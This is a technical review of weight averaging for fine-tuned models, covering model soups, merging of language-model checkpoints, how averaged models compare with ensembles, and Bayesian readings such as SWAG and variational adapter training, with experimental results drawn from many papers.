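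In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) tested averaging on their own one-billion-parameter mathematics model. They continued training from one base checkpoint in three parallel runs on about 6 billion tokens, with different data orders and learning rates, and averaged the resulting models equally. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, the three runs scored 73.0%, 74.6% and 71.6% when the prompt led the model to reason before answering. The averaged model scored 80.2%, solving 28 more problems than the best run. Without the reasoning prompt, the averaged model scored 68.4% and the best run 67.4%, a difference of only five problems, which could easily be chance.

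A second evaluation, with worked examples in the prompt, was less favourable to the soup. Compared with the base checkpoint, the soup gained 8 points on MATH-500 with reasoning but lost 1.5 without it. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the soup scored 63.5% without reasoning, while the base checkpoint scored 80.5%. Prignano and colleagues suspect that the MATH-style examples suited GSM8K poorly and that the soup was more sensitive to the mismatch. This evaluation did not include the three individual runs, so the extra training may have caused the loss, rather than the averaging. The developers released the soup but built their final model on the base checkpoint.

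### Whether several runs are necessary

A soup might be robust on shifted data simply because averaging brings it closer to the pretrained model, rather than because it combines different models. If K fine-tuning updates have the same length r and are perpendicular to one another, their mean has length r/√K. A soup of five such models is therefore less than half as far from the pretrained model as each ingredient. Developers can get this effect from one run by moving a fine-tuned model part of the way back to its pretrained parameters. WiSE-FT (2021) does this and is known to improve accuracy on shifted data.

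Wortsman and colleagues compared soups with individual fine-tuned CLIP models moved back by varying amounts towards the pretrained model. For a given ImageNet accuracy, the soups did better on the shifted sets than any of these individual models. Moving a soup back towards the pretrained model improved its accuracy on those sets further. So shrinking the update helps, but it does not account for the whole gain.

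Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues propose a more selective way to shrink a single update, called MonoSoup. For each layer, they subtract the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned ones and split the difference into strong and weak directions by singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into independent directions ranked by size. They then multiply the strong part by 1 − λ and the weak part by λ, where

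λ = ρ + (1 − ρ)c

Here ρ is the squared ratio of the largest weak singular value to the largest singular value overall, and c is the square root of the weak part's share of the update's squared size. If ρ is 0.04 and that share is 0.25 (invented figures), c is 0.5 and λ is 0.52. The strong part then shrinks to 48% and the weak part to 52%.

The method helped poor checkpoints most. The CLIP model that was worst on the shifted sets improved from 36.7% to 42.8% on them. The model that was best on ImageNet rose from 48.0% to 48.9% on the shifted sets and stayed at about 80.3% on ImageNet, below the greedy soup on both measures. A variant with a manually chosen boundary between strong and weak directions reached 51.6% on the shifted sets, slightly above either soup, but only 78.3% on ImageNet. It also started from the checkpoint that was already best on the shifted sets, which took all 70 runs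 and a test on shifted data to find.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues repeated the test on three fine-tuned versions of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. MonoSoup gained 0.7 to 1.9 points over the fine-tuned versions on five benchmarks, roughly as much as merging two of them with a method called Model Stock. They did not include a plain average of the three in their main comparison. On this evidence, a team with only one checkpoint can get part of a soup's benefit, but there is little reason to discard checkpoints when many are already available.

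Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also merged every pair of the 70 CLIP models with Model Stock, which averages two updates and moves the result closer to the pretrained model the wider the angle between them. Many merged models were worse than the better model in the pair, and they report that the pairs that gained on both ImageNet and the shifted sets had well-aligned updates. Wortsman and colleagues had found larger gains from less aligned updates, but they measured gains over the pair's mean accuracy, which is easier to beat than the better model's accuracy, and left out models trained at the highest learning rates. Both results could hold if moderate differences between good models are useful but a very wide angle often means that one training run went wrong.

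### Unrelated fine-tunes of one base model

The models in the main CLIP soups were all fine-tuned on the same task. Wortsman and colleagues also averaged the original CLIP with six versions fine-tuned on different image datasets, and tested the result on CIFAR-100, which none of these models had been trained on. The averaged model was 6.4 percentage points more accurate than the original, though its accuracy depended considerably on which models were included.

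*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* applies the idea to language models that independent developers had fine-tuned for unrelated purposes. It uses four base models, two versions each of Llama 3 and Qwen3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each base model, the researchers drew 15 random sets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 of its 12 fine-tuned checkpoints. They merged each set, as well as all 12 checkpoints, and scored the results on 16 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

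The most successful of the six merging methods was Task Arithmetic, which works with each checkpoint's difference from the base:

merged model = W₀ + λ Σ α_i(W_i − W₀)

This is the uniform soup when every α_i is 1/K and λ is 1. The study lists all these values as 1, which would add the updates, but elsewhere describes the method as effectively averaging them. It did not test model soups under that name, so its results are only indirect evidence about them.

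Only 25% of the individual checkpoints beat their base model, and the average checkpoint scored 1.1 points below it. Merges of two random checkpoints matched the base on average. Every merge of six or more beat the base, by 0.7 points on average for six and 1.0 for all twelve. Unrelated updates from one base can therefore be compatible enough to merge without lowering performance, and the merged model can be better than the typical checkpoint in it. However, the gain is small for twelve separate fine-tuning efforts.

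The study also reports that, for three of the four base models, merged models usually beat the best individual checkpoint. This result is hard to rely on because the same comparison lists 17% to 75% of the individual checkpoints as better than the supposed best one.

Two of the more elaborate methods did considerably worse, scoring on average 2.4 and 5.4 points below the base model with all twelve checkpoints. They also moved the parameters much further from the base, often several times as far as Task Arithmetic did. The experimenters suggest that this took the merged models out of the low-loss basin. That fits the results for CLIP and BERT at high learning rates, although the methods differ in other ways too.

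The benchmarks measured general ability, and the experimenters ran them without the chat formatting normally used with instruction-tuned models. A one-point gain on these tests does not show whether a merged model still follows instructions, writes code or uses another language as well as the checkpoint trained for that skill.

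## How close does an averaged model come to an ensemble?

An averaged model can match an ensemble's accuracy when its checkpoints have similar weights, and it sometimes does better on unfamiliar data. It is less well calibrated than an ensemble, meaning its confidence matches its accuracy less closely. It also gives one answer instead of several, so it doesn't show where the checkpoints disagree.

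### Why ensembles help

The standard recipe for ensembles of neural networks comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They train the same network several times (five by default) on the whole dataset, with different random starting parameters and data orders, then average the predicted probabilities equally. Training each network on its own random resample, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, made results worse in their experiments.

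Suppose two models assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct answer. Their losses are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. An ensemble that averages the two probabilities assigns the answer 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. Because the negative logarithm is convex, an ensemble's loss can never exceed the mean loss of its members. It can still exceed the loss of the best member, as it does here.

Ensembling also lowers confidence selectively. If three models each give an answer a probability of 0.95, the ensemble does too. If they give it 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, the ensemble's probability is 0.65. Models tend to disagree more on questions they get wrong, so confidence falls mostly on those questions. Ensembling cannot help when every model is confident of the same wrong answer.

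Storing five copies of a large language model takes a lot of space. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, avoided this by training five low-rank adapters on one shared copy of LLaMA-13B. The model is 25 GB on disk, and each adapter is only 30 MB. This saves memory but not computation, because the model still has to process each question once per adapter. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) develops the same idea mainly for image models.

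Wang and colleagues tested their ensembles on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Ensembling usually improved both accuracy and calibration, though the gains shrank as they added more adapters. The adapters differed in their random starting values and in the order of the training data. Either difference alone was enough for an ensemble to help, and data order seemed to matter more.

The ensembles were still badly overconfident when training data was scarce. On science and mathematics questions, with only 411 training examples, Wang and colleagues report an accuracy of 41% and a calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.40. The loss was 4.04, whereas spreading the probability evenly over the four options would give 1.39. Very strong weight decay, which kept the adapters small, prevented this increase in loss. Combining it with ensembling gave the lowest losses.

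### Averaging parameters as an approximation

Let f(θ) be a network's output for one fixed input. For simplicity, θ is a single parameter here. Near the weighted average θ̄, a Taylor expansion gives the output of checkpoint k as

f(θ_k) ≈ f(θ̄) + f′(θ̄)(θ_k − θ̄) + ½f″(θ̄)(θ_k − θ̄)²

An ensemble takes the weighted mean of these outputs. The middle term then disappears, because the weighted deviations from θ̄ sum to zero by definition. What remains is

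Σ w_k f(θ_k) − f(θ̄) ≈ ½f″(θ̄) Σ w_k(θ_k − θ̄)²

To first order, averaging the checkpoints' parameters gives the same result as averaging their outputs, whatever the averaging coefficients. The difference between the two grows with the curvature of the output and with the squared spread of the checkpoints.

The function f(θ) = θ² shows how quickly the gap between averaging outputs and averaging parameters can grow. For θ = 1 and θ = 1.2, the outputs are 1 and 1.44, which average 1.22, while the averaged parameter, 1.1, gives 1.21. For θ = 1 and θ = −1, both outputs are 1, so their average is 1, but the averaged parameter is 0 and gives 0. The second pair is ten times further apart than the first, and its gap is a hundred times larger.

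The formula uses the curvature of the network's output with respect to its parameters, not the curvature of the loss. If the output were linear in the parameters, the averaged model would be identical to the ensemble, even though the loss could still be bowl-shaped. The averaged model would then cancel errors as well as the ensemble does, but would require running only one model.

An ensemble can average its models' probabilities or their logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues average probabilities, while Wortsman and colleagues average logits when comparing ensembles with soups. The choice affects the ensemble's confidence. If two models give "yes" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5, averaging the probabilities gives 0.75, and averaging the logits gives 0.91. The weight-averaged model approximates both kinds of ensemble to first order.

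### Which has the lower loss?

A gap between the outputs does not show which method is better. Wortsman and colleagues derived an approximation for the difference in loss between a soup of two models and an ensemble of their logits. With coefficients 1 − α and α, it reads

soup loss − ensemble loss ≈ ½α(1 − α)(−C + β²V)

C is the second derivative of the soup's loss with respect to α, so it measures how sharply the loss curves along the line between the models. V measures how much the two models' logits differ, and β is a scale factor that calibrates the soup's confidence.

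For a given input, the two models' logits differ by some amount for each class. V is the variance of these differences across the classes, weighted by the soup's probabilities and averaged over inputs. With two classes and differences of 2 and 0, the variance is 1 if the soup gives each class a probability of 0.5, but only about 0.04 if it gives one class 0.99. V is therefore small when the models are similar or the soup gives one class nearly all the probability.

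The −C term favors the soup when the loss is convex along the line, and the V term always favors the ensemble. Subtracting β²V from C removes the curvature that the loss would have even if the logits changed linearly, because the loss is a curved function of the logits. The remaining curvature comes from the logits themselves, and only this part separates the soup from the ensemble. In an invented example with α = ½, β = 1 and V = 0.5, the soup's loss is about 0.04 below the ensemble's when C is 0.8 and about 0.04 above it when C is 0.2. If a loss barrier makes C negative, both terms favor the ensemble.

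Wortsman and colleagues tested the formula on 21 pairs of CLIP models, with α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, using ImageNet and the five shifted test sets. Once they excluded models trained at the highest learning rate, 0.0001, the predictions correlated strongly with the measured differences in loss and error. The predicted loss difference also generally had the right sign. The formula predicted differences in error much less well without the calibration factor.

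The excluded models are the ones most likely to have left the shared basin, so the formula is least reliable where averaging is most likely to fail. It also requires both models' logits on test data, which are enough to score the ensemble directly, so the formula is mainly useful as an explanation.

In the main CLIP experiment, an equal ensemble scored 81.19% on ImageNet and 50.77% on the shifted sets, within 0.2 points of the greedy soup on both. An ensemble with greedily chosen members scored 81.90% on ImageNet but only 49.44% on the shifted sets. For the much larger ViT-G, the greedy ensemble and the greedy soup scored almost the same on ImageNet, and the soup scored 0.7 points higher on the shifted sets.

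Among random pairs of CLIP models, soups and ensembles had similar accuracy at low learning rates, as the Taylor argument predicts for models whose weights have changed little. At high learning rates, ensembles did better than soups, but both did better at moderate rates.

Distillation also produces a single model from an ensemble, by training a new model to reproduce the ensemble's outputs. Wortsman and colleagues tried this with three CLIP models trained on differently altered images. The best distilled model at a learning rate of 0.00003 scored 79.79% on ImageNet and 45.63% on the shifted sets, while a soup of the three scored 80.24% and 47.97%. Distillation also required running all three models at every training step.

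### Different enough, but close enough

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analyze the same approximation from the perspective of prediction errors. For K models from equally good training procedures, and with squared error as the loss, they show that the averaged model's expected error is

bias² + variance/K + ((K − 1)/K) × covariance + a term of order Δ²

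Bias is the error of the mean prediction over all possible training runs. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from run to run, and covariance measures how much two runs err in the same direction. These three terms give the error of an ensemble. The error of an averaged model has a fourth, the locality term, in which Δ is the largest distance between a model's parameters and the average.

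If the squared bias is 1, the variance 4 and the covariance 2, one model has an expected error of 5. An ensemble of four has an expected error of 1 + 1 + 1.5 = 3.5, and adding more models can't bring it below 3.

Averaging reduces variance but not bias. Ramé and colleagues argue that it therefore helps when test images look different from training images but the rule for labelling them is unchanged, because variance is then the main problem. It fails when a misleading clue in the training data has a different relation to the label in the test data. For example, weight averaging did not help on ColoredMNIST, a set of colored digits in which color predicts the label during training but the relation is reversed in the test.

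This analysis is partly an alternative to the flat-minimum explanation. Flatness alone does not explain why sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that seeks flat regions directly, does worse on shifted data than weight averaging.

The formula's covariance and locality terms are hard to reduce together. Reducing the covariance requires models that make different errors, which usually means that their parameters must differ. But larger differences between the parameters increase the locality term, and eventually the average stops resembling an ensemble. Ramé and colleagues therefore average models trained with only moderately different settings, which is essentially a model soup.

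Ramé and colleagues tested weight averaging on Office-Home, a collection of pictures in four styles, by training on three styles and testing on the fourth, artworks. Models from different runs shared fewer errors than checkpoints from one run. As more models were averaged, up to 60, averages across runs gradually came to outperform averages of checkpoints from one run. But with extreme settings, or with different starting values for the final layer, the average could be worse than its members.

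Ramé and colleagues compared an averaged model with an ensemble over five image datasets and found differences of less than half a percentage point. With 20 runs and a randomly initialized final layer, the averaged model scored 66.8% and the ensemble 67.1%. When they trained the final layer first, which keeps the later runs closer together, the averaged model scored 67.6% and the ensemble 67.2%. Averaging checkpoints within the best single run gave 66.6% and 67.1% in the two setups, so most of the gain over an ordinary model did not require averaging across runs.

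In the second setup, the averaged model beat the ensemble it was supposed to approximate. The decomposition allows this because it gives the order of the locality term but not its sign. The formula from Wortsman and colleagues does indicate when the difference should favor the averaged model.

A shared starting point also limits how much an ensemble can gain. Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025), in *Asymmetric Duos*, note that ensembles of fine-tuned models improve much less than ensembles of models trained from scratch, because fine-tuned models tend to end up in the same loss basin. An averaged model may therefore match an ensemble partly because the ensemble's members differ little.

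### What the average gives up

An averaged model can match an ensemble's accuracy without matching its calibration, because accuracy depends only on which answer ranks first. Wortsman and colleagues compared averaging and ensembling 20 models that differed only in random seed. Ensembling improved calibration, but averaging did not.

Averaging also loses the members' separate predictions, so the averaged model provides no measure of how much they disagree. Suppose an ensemble gives "yes" a probability of 0.5. If every member gave 0.5, the variance between members is 0, which suggests that the question is open. If half gave 0 and half gave 1, the variance is 0.25, which suggests that the training data did not settle the answer. With an ensemble, a developer could send questions with high variance to a person.

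Some methods keep one main model and recover part of this information. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) lists several that estimate a spread around a single trained adapter, either from the curvature of the loss or from the checkpoints of the run. Zhou and colleagues instead add a second, much smaller model and combine the logits:

combined logits = a × large model's logits + b × small model's logits

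Zhou and colleagues choose a and b to minimize the loss on validation data. On image classification, adding a small model increased computation by 10–20%, improved accuracy, and made it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones by their confidence. The method also worked when the large model was a soup. They did not test it on language models.

### The case for separate adapters

Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan (2026), in *Soft Specialists*, argue that fine-tuning data often contains conflicting demands that no single set of parameters can satisfy. They train K adapters together and combine their predictions. If adapter k gives the correct response a probability of p_k, the loss on that example is

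−(1/γ) log[(1/K) Σ p_k^γ]

where γ is a setting between 0 and 1 (they write it as α). As γ approaches 0, this becomes the mean of the adapters' individual losses, so each adapter has to do well on all the data. At γ = 1, it is the loss of the ensemble's averaged probability, and an adapter can be poor on examples that others handle well.

The setting γ controls how much each adapter learns from each example. Adapter k's share is p_k^γ divided by the sum of these powers over all adapters, where p_k is the probability it gives the response. If two adapters give a response probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their shares are equal at γ = 0, two thirds and one third at γ = 0.5, and 0.8 and 0.2 at γ = 1. When γ is above 0, the adapter that is already better on an example learns more from it, so the adapters specialize. Long responses exaggerate this effect. If one adapter gives each of 100 tokens a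 probability 5% higher than its rival does, its share is more than 99% at γ = 1, which is a reason to choose a lower value.

A small example from Cordero-Encinar and colleagues shows why specialists can be worth keeping. A generalist gives each of two observations a probability of 0.3. One specialist gives them 0.9 and 0.01, and another 0.01 and 0.9. The generalist alone has a joint likelihood of 0.09, against 0.009 for either specialist alone. But an equally weighted ensemble of the two specialists gives each observation a probability of 0.455, for a joint likelihood of 0.21. In this example, their method puts more weight on each specialist than on the generalist once γ exceeds about 0.56.

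Averaging the specialists' parameters would not necessarily give 0.455 as well. Training that rewards adapters for behaving differently may also push them too far apart for the Taylor approximation to hold.

Cordero-Encinar and colleagues tested ensembles on three language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, eight adapters behaved alike at γ = 0 but specialized at γ = 0.8, mainly by improving on questions the base model had answered wrongly.

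They also trained ten adapters on human preferences and measured how often each refused requests. On borderline requests, the variance in refusal between adapters roughly doubled when γ rose from 0 to 0.8, for example from 0.060 to 0.141 in the largest model. On openly harmful requests, it hardly changed (0.047 and 0.046). The extra disagreement was therefore mostly on requests where the right response is least clear, and it could not have been measured from a single averaged model.

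This is evidence that disagreement between separate adapters can flag difficult requests. The experiment did not compare that disagreement with the correct decision on each request, so it does not show whether disagreement identifies wrong refusals. Both settings also kept the adapters separate, so the experiment does not measure how much accuracy or calibration averaging them would lose.

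## When is an averaged model a Bayesian posterior mean?

An averaged model approximates a posterior mean when its checkpoints fluctuate around a single minimum and the loss there is close to quadratic. Fine-tuning runs only partly meet these conditions. Bayesian model averaging differs from using even an exact posterior mean because it combines the predictions of many parameter settings. In experiments with language models, keeping only the mean usually reduces accuracy slightly but can make calibration much worse.

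### Training noise as sampling

Bayes' rule applies to parameter settings as it does to models A and B, except that there are infinitely many candidates. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, define the loss L(θ) as the average negative log-likelihood of N training examples plus a term for the prior. The posterior density is then proportional to

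exp(−N × L(θ))

With 10,000 examples, a setting whose loss is 0.001 higher than another's has a density about 22,000 times lower.

Near a minimum with curvature h, this posterior is a Gaussian with variance 1/(Nh). The fluctuations of gradient descent at a constant learning rate η have a variance of about ηs²/(2h), where s² is the variance of the gradient noise. The two variances are equal when

η = 2/(Ns²)

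If N is 10,000 and s² is 0.02, this rate is 0.01. A checkpoint saved late in such a run is effectively a random draw from the posterior, and the average of many of these checkpoints estimates the posterior mean.

With more than one parameter, a single learning rate usually can't match the posterior in every direction. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 and another a curvature of 100, and the gradient noise is proportional to the curvature. The posterior variances are 1/N and 1/(100N), but the run has the same variance in both directions. Mandt and colleagues' formula for the best compromise gives a variance of about 0.02/N, which is 50 times too small in the flat direction and twice too large in the steep one.

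Multiplying each gradient by a suitable matrix would correct this, but the matrix needs a row and a column for every parameter. Mandt and colleagues tried it on three regression problems with 3 to 11 input features. They measured the mismatch with the posterior using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. On protein-structure data with eight features, the divergence was 1,001 with a single learning rate and 1.8 with the full matrix. On wine ratings, the full matrix reduced it from 18.7 to 0.7.

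On a quadratic loss, the average of the checkpoints can estimate the posterior mean even if their spread makes them poor posterior samples. Their fluctuations center on the minimum at any stable learning rate, and a Gaussian posterior has its mean there too. But ordinary training is also meant to find this minimum, so in this case the Bayesian interpretation doesn't change which model the developer is looking for.

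### How many passes an average needs

Mandt and colleagues also calculate how far the average is from the minimum. Under favorable assumptions, the average of one full pass over the data has the same covariance as the posterior, so it is equivalent to one posterior sample, not to the posterior mean. Averaging over k passes divides the variance by k. After three passes the typical error is 58% of the posterior's standard deviation, and reducing it to 10% takes a hundred passes.

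Mandt and colleagues argue that, under favorable assumptions, no method that relies only on noisy gradients can produce more than one independent posterior sample per pass through the data. A three-pass fine-tuning run would then contain at most about three independent samples, however many checkpoints the developer saves. The assumptions include that the model could have generated the data, and that the averaging window is long enough for the run to move freely even in the flattest directions.

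### Where fine-tuning departs from the theory

The Gaussian result depends on four assumptions:

- The noise in the gradients is Gaussian.
- Its covariance is the same throughout the region the run visits. The match to the posterior also requires some noise in every direction.
- The learning rate is small enough to treat training as continuous motion.
- The loss in that region is quadratic and curves upward in every direction.

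The run must also be long enough that its starting point no longer affects the checkpoints, which is doubtful in fine-tuning. With 10,000 examples in batches of 32, three passes take about 940 steps. In a direction where ηh is 0.0001, the run is then still 91% as far from the minimum as when it started. Averaging its checkpoints gives a point between the pretrained model and the minimum, and the distance between checkpoints reflects progress toward the minimum more than uncertainty.

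If the learning rate falls during training, the checkpoints never settle into one distribution, and the late ones are too similar to represent the posterior's spread. Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW, the usual choice for language models, also keep changing how they scale each parameter's step. The theory can handle a fixed scaling, but that scaling changes the shape of the distribution. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, changes only the distribution's width.

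In *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2019), Maddox, Garipov and colleagues checked some of the theory's assumptions on image classifiers. The total gradient noise was nearly constant late in training, as the theory requires. But at the end of one run the curvature ranged from −272 to 3,580, so the loss curved downward in at least one direction. The formula for the best learning rate gave about 4, while a practical rate was 0.1. Maddox and colleagues suspect that large networks have too little gradient noise in many directions. For deep networks, treating checkpoints as posterior samples is therefore an approximation that needs to be tested.

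### SWAG, step by step

Maddox and colleagues nevertheless turned the idea into a practical method, called SWA-Gaussian or SWAG. It extends stochastic weight averaging by recording how the checkpoints vary as well as their mean:

1. Start from a trained model and continue with a constant, fairly high learning rate.
2. At regular intervals, usually once per pass, update a running mean of each parameter and a running mean of its square.
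3. Subtract the current running mean from the current checkpoint, and store the last K of these differences.
4. At the end, calculate each parameter's variance as the mean of its squares minus the square of its mean. These variances form the diagonal covariance.
5. Calculate a second, low-rank covariance from the K stored differences, and average the two.
6. Draw new parameter settings from a Gaussian with this mean and covariance.
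7. Run the model once with each setting and average the predicted probabilities equally.

If a parameter has the values 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 in four checkpoints, its mean is 1.0 and the mean of its squares is 1.05. Its variance is 0.05, so most samples fall within about 0.22 of the mean.

The low-rank part records which parameters vary together. Suppose two parameters are (1.2, 0.8) in one checkpoint and (0.8, 1.2) in another, so they sum to 2 in both. Sampling each parameter separately could give (1.2, 1.2), which resembles neither checkpoint. Samples based on the stored differences keep the sum at 2.

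Maddox and colleagues plotted the loss around the mean for several image classifiers. The loss rose slowly in the directions where the checkpoints varied most and quickly where they varied less, as a good approximation to the posterior should predict. These plots cover only the few directions that the training run explored, and Maddox and colleagues expect SWAG to underestimate the variance in most others.

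The sampled models usually predicted better than the mean alone. SWAG lowered the test perplexity of a recurrent network, an older type of language model, from 56.7 to 56.3 on one standard text collection and from 65.0 to 64.1 on another. On CIFAR-100, SWAG with a single training run had a loss of 0.66, compared with 0.69 for an ensemble of three separately trained networks and 0.65 for an ensemble of five. SWAG still has to run the network for each sampled model, and Maddox and colleagues used 30.

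### SWAG for language-model adapters

Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, applied SWAG to low-rank adapters for LLaMA-2-7B. They trained at a constant learning rate, drew 15 samples, and tested on multiple-choice questions. They also repeated the whole procedure five times and combined the outputs. On the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions, the results were:

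| Method | Easy: accuracy (%) | Easy: loss | Hard: accuracy (%) | Hard: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.3 | 0.68 | 57.8 | 1.14 |
| Ensemble of five ordinary runs | 77.5 | 0.67 | 57.6 | 1.08 |
| Checkpoint average | 82.7 | 1.06 | 63.5 | 1.87 |
| SWAG samples | 80.9 | 0.62 | 62.3 | 1.12 |
| Ensemble of five checkpoint averages | 83.7 | 0.74 | 67.3 | 1.19 |
| SWAG samples from five runs | 83.7 | 0.53 | 66.5 | 0.91 |

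The checkpoint average was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning but far too confident. It answered nearly two thirds of the hard questions correctly, yet its loss on them was 1.87, worse than the 1.39 that comes from giving every answer equal probability. Sampling around the same mean reduced the loss to 1.12 and lowered accuracy by about one point. It also reduced the loss on the other two question sets. The averaged runs used a different learning-rate schedule from ordinary fine-tuning, so averaging may not account for all of the extra accuracy or confidence.

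Sampling did not fully correct the overconfidence on unfamiliar questions. Onal and colleagues trained adapters on elementary science questions and tested them on law questions from MMLU. The loss was 1.40 with ordinary fine-tuning, 2.39 with the checkpoint average and 1.64 with SWAG samples. The checkpoint average and the SWAG samples were both about 40% accurate, six percentage points better than ordinary fine-tuning.

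### Learning the mean and variance directly

Variational learning fits a simple distribution q to the posterior during training, instead of estimating it afterwards from checkpoints. Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, fine-tuned adapters with an optimizer called IVON, which gives every adapter parameter its own mean and variance and minimizes

average loss of models drawn from q + (1/λ) × KL(q, prior)

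KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The average loss penalizes variation in parameters that affect the predictions strongly. The KL term keeps q from shrinking to a single point. The resulting variance of a parameter is

v = 1/(λ(h + δ))

where h is the estimated curvature, δ is the weight decay (a steady pull of parameters towards zero) and λ acts as the size of the dataset. When λ is N and δ is zero, v is the posterior variance 1/(Nh) from the quadratic example. If λ is 10,000, a parameter with h + δ = 1 has a standard deviation of 0.01, and one with h + δ = 0.01 has a standard deviation of 0.1.

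At each step, IVON draws one setting from q, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update both the means and the curvature estimates. This added less than 1% to the time per step. After training, Cong and colleagues also set to zero the 10% of adapter parameters with the highest variance.

Llama-3.2-3B was fine-tuned on six sets of reasoning questions, and predictions from the learned mean were compared with predictions averaged over 10 samples. BLoB, a similar method, learns a variance for only one of an adapter's two matrices.

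| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5 | 18.7 | 1.74 |
| IVON, mean | 80.8 | 13.3 | 0.80 |
| IVON, 10 samples | 80.7 | 10.1 | 0.65 |
| BLoB, mean | 80.1 | 10.9 | 0.65 |
| BLoB, 10 samples | 78.4 | 5.4 | 0.52 |

IVON's mean alone provided 0.94 of the 1.09 reduction in loss relative to AdamW, with no extra computation at inference. Sampling from IVON improved calibration further and barely changed accuracy, whereas sampling from BLoB lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Removing parameters may explain some of IVON's advantage over AdamW, but not the difference between IVON's mean and its samples, because Cong and colleagues removed parameters in the same way for both.

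IVON's mean was much better calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning, whereas the checkpoint averages of Onal and colleagues were worse calibrated. One likely reason is that IVON calculates every gradient at randomly shifted weights, so its mean has to lie where nearby weights also work well. A checkpoint average is not trained this way. Results for IVON's mean are therefore evidence about posterior means, but they do not show that averaging saved checkpoints would work as well.

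*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible posterior for adapters and proves that it reduces to an ordinary adapter as the uncertainty shrinks to zero. The posterior mean has the same low-rank form as an ordinary adapter and can represent the same functions, so any benefit from using the mean alone must come from how it was trained. The paper reports reductions in calibration error of up to 84%, using about 1.2 times the resources needed to train ordinary adapters.

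### Using the spread to choose an answer

Averaging predictions is harder for free text because two models may phrase the same answer differently. Cong and colleagues used a decoding method developed by Daheim and colleagues (2025). The method draws several models from the posterior, generates several answers with each, and returns the answer that agrees best with the others. For mathematical problems, this is a majority vote on the final number.

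With Qwen-2.5-3B on GSM8K and 32 answers per problem, AdamW reached 66.9% and IVON's mean reached 68.3%. Drawing the 32 answers from four sampled models gave 68.7%, about five more correct answers on the whole test than IVON's mean. Sampling models helped more as the number of answers grew. With 512 answers from 64 models, Cong and colleagues report a gain of 3.7%, apparently over AdamW. On a coding test, AdamW scored highest on two of the four measures.

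The width of the posterior can also be adjusted after training. Cong and colleagues multiplied λ by a factor τ, which narrows the distribution and leaves only the mean as τ becomes very large. They took adapters trained on elementary science and tested them on college-level questions in five subjects. The unadjusted samples scored 41.8% with a loss of 1.27, samples with τ = 5 scored 42.9% with a loss of 1.28, and the mean scored 42.4% with a loss of 1.29. Keeping only the mean did almost no harm in this test, in contrast to the results for checkpoint averages on law questions.

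### One posterior mode or several

The posterior of a neural network has many peaks, called modes. For the network that computes |x|, if the prior treats both orderings of the hidden units alike, so does the posterior, and the exact posterior mean is a network that outputs zero for every input. An average over the whole posterior can therefore be useless, and only the mean around a single mode is a sensible target for weight averaging.

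For adapters, averaging each of the two factors separately and then multiplying the averages gives the same mean as averaging their products if the factors vary independently, as IVON assumes. Cong and colleagues note that even then, the product of two Gaussian factors is not Gaussian.

Predictions can still be averaged across modes. In Onal and colleagues' experiments, an ensemble of five ordinary adapters hardly improved on one, but SWAG samples from five runs clearly beat SWAG samples from one. Sampling around each mode and using several modes seem to help in different ways. In *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference*, Dold, Sommer and colleagues (2026) point out that other studies of adapters found single-mode methods better than ensembles, contrary to the usual result for neural networks.

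Dold and colleagues looked at what lies between the modes. They fine-tuned separate adapters for Qwen2.5-7B and found loss barriers on the straight lines between them, but curved paths of low loss around the barriers. In its simplest form, such a path is

θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₀ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁ + t²θ₂, with t from 0 to 1

The endpoints θ₀ and θ₂ are finished adapters, and θ₁ is a set of parameters that bends the path between them. For each batch, the training program picks a random t and adjusts θ₁ to lower the loss at that point on the path. Longer paths join several such pieces.

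Averaging independently trained adapters seems risky because of the barriers, but averaging the complete models may still work. Dold and colleagues interpolate the two factors of each adapter separately, which can create a barrier even between adapters whose factors have the same product.

To make a prediction, they run the model at equally spaced points on the path and average the outputs. They report that these models disagree more, without a loss of performance. Part of that disagreement was deliberate, because training rewarded different predictions at distant points. More disagreement is therefore not by itself evidence of better uncertainty estimates.

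Dold and colleagues also considered weighting each point by the likelihood of the training data, as Bayes' rule seems to suggest, but equal weights gave the most robust results. They explain that the path had already been fitted to those data, so weighting by likelihood would count the data twice and concentrate the average on a few points. The same reasoning applies to checkpoints that behave like posterior samples. A run at the right constant learning rate already visits more probable parameter settings more often, so the equally weighted mean is the correct estimate of the posterior mean, and giving the most likely checkpoints extra weight would distort it.

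## Should every parameter be averaged with the same weights?

Using separate averaging coefficients for each parameter helps most when the checkpoints were fine-tuned on different tasks. The usual method gives a checkpoint more weight on the parameters its predictions are most sensitive to. When the checkpoints were all trained on the same data, the theoretical case for separate coefficients is weaker, and the reported gains come from small tests.

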